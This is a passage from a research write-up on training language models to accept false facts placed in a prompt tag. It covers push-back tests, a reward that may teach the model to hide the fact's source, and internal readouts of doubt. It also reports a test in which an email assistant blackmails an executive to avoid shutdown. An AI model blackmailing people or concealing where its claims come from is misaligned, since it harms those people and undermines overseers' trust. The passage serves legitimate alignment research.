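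Runs with more facts also trained for longer, because each fact came with 100 documents and the model read every document once. The largest run had 100 times as many steps as the smallest. A smaller experiment suggests that the variety of facts matters more than the number of documents. With 40 facts and no added chat examples, the belief rate was 0.21 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. The run with 500 documents per fact used twice as many documents in total as the 100-fact run but had a much lower belief rate, although the two runs also differed in other ways.

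The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which makes the test easier, so Sutradhar and Roger also tested the model on 50 false claims from two public datasets. One claim was that the actor Akshay Kumar is a haiku poet. The model held these claims at a rate of only about 0.16 after training on 100 facts, but about 0.6 after training on 4,000. This is good evidence that the skill extends beyond one generator's style when the model is trained on more facts.

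### Comparison with a model for each fact

For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 ordinary SDF models, each on 10,000 documents about one fact. The tag-trained model came close to these per-fact models in three of the four categories on questions about a fact's consequences and on rough estimates that depend on the fact. On practical tasks, such as debugging code or writing a travel itinerary, it mentioned the prompt much more often than the per-fact models did.

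Facts dated after the cutoff were the exception on every test, with the tag-trained model falling well short of the per-fact models. Such facts should be the easiest to implant, because nothing in the model's existing knowledge contradicts them. Sutradhar and Roger think the tag-trained model attributes these facts to the prompt because it has no other knowledge of the events. A per-fact model was trained on thousands of articles about the event and has no prompt stating the fact.

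The per-fact models were clearly better under pressure. One test asks questions that assume the true fact, so the model has to contradict the user, and the per-fact models led in every category. In the *push-back* test, the user asks whether a claim is accurate, then objects twice, the second time saying that authoritative references state the opposite. In a run with 80 facts, the tag-trained model still held the false fact at the end of 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model with ordinary prompting.

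The scores also depend on a judge model, which can be lenient. In one published example, the false fact is that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015, and the model's reasoning dates Python "as per the given account". The judge passed this response as never mentioning the prompt. That decision is understandable, because the question asked for an answer based on "this account", but the example is weak evidence that the model believes the false fact.

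### Reinforcement learning and the objection to it

The tag-trained model still sometimes attributed its claims to the provided facts, as though it were following an order. Sutradhar and Roger trained against this habit with *reinforcement learning*, which scores a model's own responses and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A response scored 1 if it met the standard for the belief rate and 0 otherwise. They also mixed in ordinary requests and rewarded the model for matching the original model's answers.

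The method, called GRPO, has the model respond to each prompt several times, here eight, and compares the rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight responses pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two that passed have an advantage of about 1.7 and become more likely, while the other six have −0.6 and become less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. At the original model's pass rate of 0.09, this would happen in almost half of the groups (0.91⁸ ≈ 0.47), so it makes sense to train on documents first.

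The reward took several attempts to get right. An early version gave partial credit for referring to the prompt indirectly. Belief rose to 0.95, but 78% to 93% of the responses that followed the fact cited the prompt. When the learning rate was too high, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 but almost entirely stopped reasoning. A KL penalty for moving away from the starting model kept the responses normal but prevented the belief from forming, so the final version relied on the ordinary requests instead.

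The finished model cited the prompt less and matched the per-fact models on some tests. Before reinforcement learning, presenting a fact in the tag as a news article or policy document lowered the belief rate from 0.77 to about 0.4. Afterwards, the rate was at least 0.69 in every format.

One objection, which Sutradhar and Roger raise themselves, is that this trains the model on the measure used to judge it. A model can earn the reward either by learning to treat the fact as true or by learning not to mention where the fact came from, and the belief rate doesn't show which it has learned. Their main tests used different kinds of question from the training, but a habit of not mentioning the prompt could easily carry over to new questions.

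Results were mixed on the tests that the reward did not target. The model kept the false fact in 55% of push-back conversations, up from 47%, but it did slightly worse than before on questions that assume the true fact. A deeper belief should have improved both results, so reinforcement learning probably changed what the model mentions more than what it holds to be true.

### Reading doubt inside the model

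A measure that does not depend on the model's answers would help to settle this. Sutradhar and Roger use the *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It translates a hidden state from the middle of the model into words that the state makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, it first computes

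J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state at that layer and h_final is the hidden state at the last layer. The derivative measures how a small change in h_ℓ would change h_final, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging over many texts removes what is specific to a single context. Multiplying a hidden state by J gives an estimate of its effect on the last layer, and the model's usual output step turns that estimate into a score for every token.

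Sutradhar and Roger then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens expressed falsity, such as "wrong" or "mistaken". Their list had 15 English and 35 Chinese words, because Qwen's hidden states often translate into Chinese. These are the average counts just after the model has read the whole fact:

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
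| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Per-fact SDF | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Per-fact SDF | A false fact from another model's training | 0.324 |
| Tag-trained | False | 0.013 |
| Tag-trained | True | 0.010 |

The original model's hidden states clearly separate true facts from false ones, but the tag-trained model's do not. The readout was also near zero after reinforcement learning. If the model had been silently rejecting the fact while outwardly accepting it, one would expect words like "false" to appear in the readout.

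But the lens finds what a model is disposed to *say*, and the training documents never express doubt about the fact in the tag. Training on them could have made the model less likely to say "false" after a tag while it kept some other record that the fact is false. The lens also covers only single-token concepts, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete.

Further checks by Sutradhar and Roger support both readings. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same results, so the low counts don't come from using a lens made for the original model. However, training also lowered the count for untagged false statements in the system prompt, from 1.74 to a little over 0.3. The models had apparently become less likely to flag false statements in general.

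The readout also did not predict which facts would survive push-back in the tag-trained model, with a correlation of almost exactly zero. After reinforcement learning the correlation was −0.37, so facts with more signs of doubt were somewhat less likely to survive. A stricter test would train a probe on some tagged facts, true and false, and check whether it could tell true from false among the rest, as Slocum and colleagues did for SDF.

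### The sense of what is real

Training a model on confident documents about things that do not exist could make it too ready to accept other inventions. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking whether various things were real or fictional and comparing the probabilities of the two words:

p = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

They averaged p over 24 real things and subtracted its average over 24 fictional things of the same types. A difference of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means none. One set of fictional things contained well-known ones, such as Hogwarts, and the other contained newly invented ones, such as the mineral orrenite.

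| Model | Separation, known fiction | Separation, invented things | Average p for invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.008 |
| Per-fact SDF | 0.925 | 0.620 | 0.343 |
| Tag-trained | 0.985 | 0.842 | 0.116 |

All the models still gave real things a high probability of existing, but the per-fact models wrongly gave invented things, such as orrenite, about a one in three chance. Questions about a fact's consequences would not detect this kind of spread, since orrenite has nothing to do with any of the implanted facts.

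The tag-trained model kept much more of the original model's judgment, although it was trained on a thousand false facts and each per-fact model was trained on only one. The tag may have helped by signaling when to accept strange claims. The ordinary requests in its training may also have helped, so a fair test of the tag would add them to the per-fact training. Scores on three general benchmarks, MMLU, GPQA and GSM8K, hardly changed.

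### Alignment tests and larger models

Sutradhar and Roger tried the method on an alignment test in which the model is an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the inbox that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The test is whether the model blackmails him. The 8-billion-weight model almost never blackmailed him, so the results come from a version built on Qwen3.6-27B.

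They first put a fact in the tag saying that the mailbox was a live corporate account, hoping to stop the model from treating the scenario as a test. There was little to stop, since it had said so in only 5 of 120 conversations without the fact. Blackmail did not clearly change either:

| Where the claim of real deployment stood | Conversations with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 13 of 120 |
| In the tag | 8 of 120 |
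| In the system prompt, without the tag | 13 of 120 |
| In the user's message | 20 of 120 |

Instructing the model in the system prompt to put results ahead of ethics raised the number of conversations with blackmail from 11 to 23 out of 60. When the same goal was written as a fact in the tag, only 14 conversations had blackmail.

Sutradhar and Roger explain the negative results partly by the choice of model, since models of this size often already act as if an ordinary system prompt were true. A model that regularly suspects a test would be a better subject. A more basic problem is that the tag training greatly changed the behaviour the test was supposed to measure. With no added fact in either case, the 27-billion-weight model blackmailed the executive in 121 of 240 conversations before the training and in 33 of 240 afterwards. A low rate in the trained model is therefore weak evidence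 about the original one. A tester would need to make this comparison before using the method, and ideally find added training examples that keep the two rates close.

The larger model, Qwen3.6, also held the facts less convincingly. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it acted on the fact in the tag about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its responses did so without citing the prompt. Most of what looked like belief was therefore the model openly following the tag. The problem may come with size, since Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B gave similar results to Qwen3-8B. It could also be particular to Qwen3.6, the only larger model in the study.

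Sutradhar and Roger expect more capable models to be harder to convince, because they have more knowledge and are better at detecting when a statement in the prompt conflicts with it. But Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary SDF worked as well or better in larger models, perhaps because it doesn't state the false fact in the prompt. Training the 27-billion-weight model on 10,000 facts or more, then checking how often it still cites the prompt, would show whether a greater variety of facts can make up for a more capable model's resistance.
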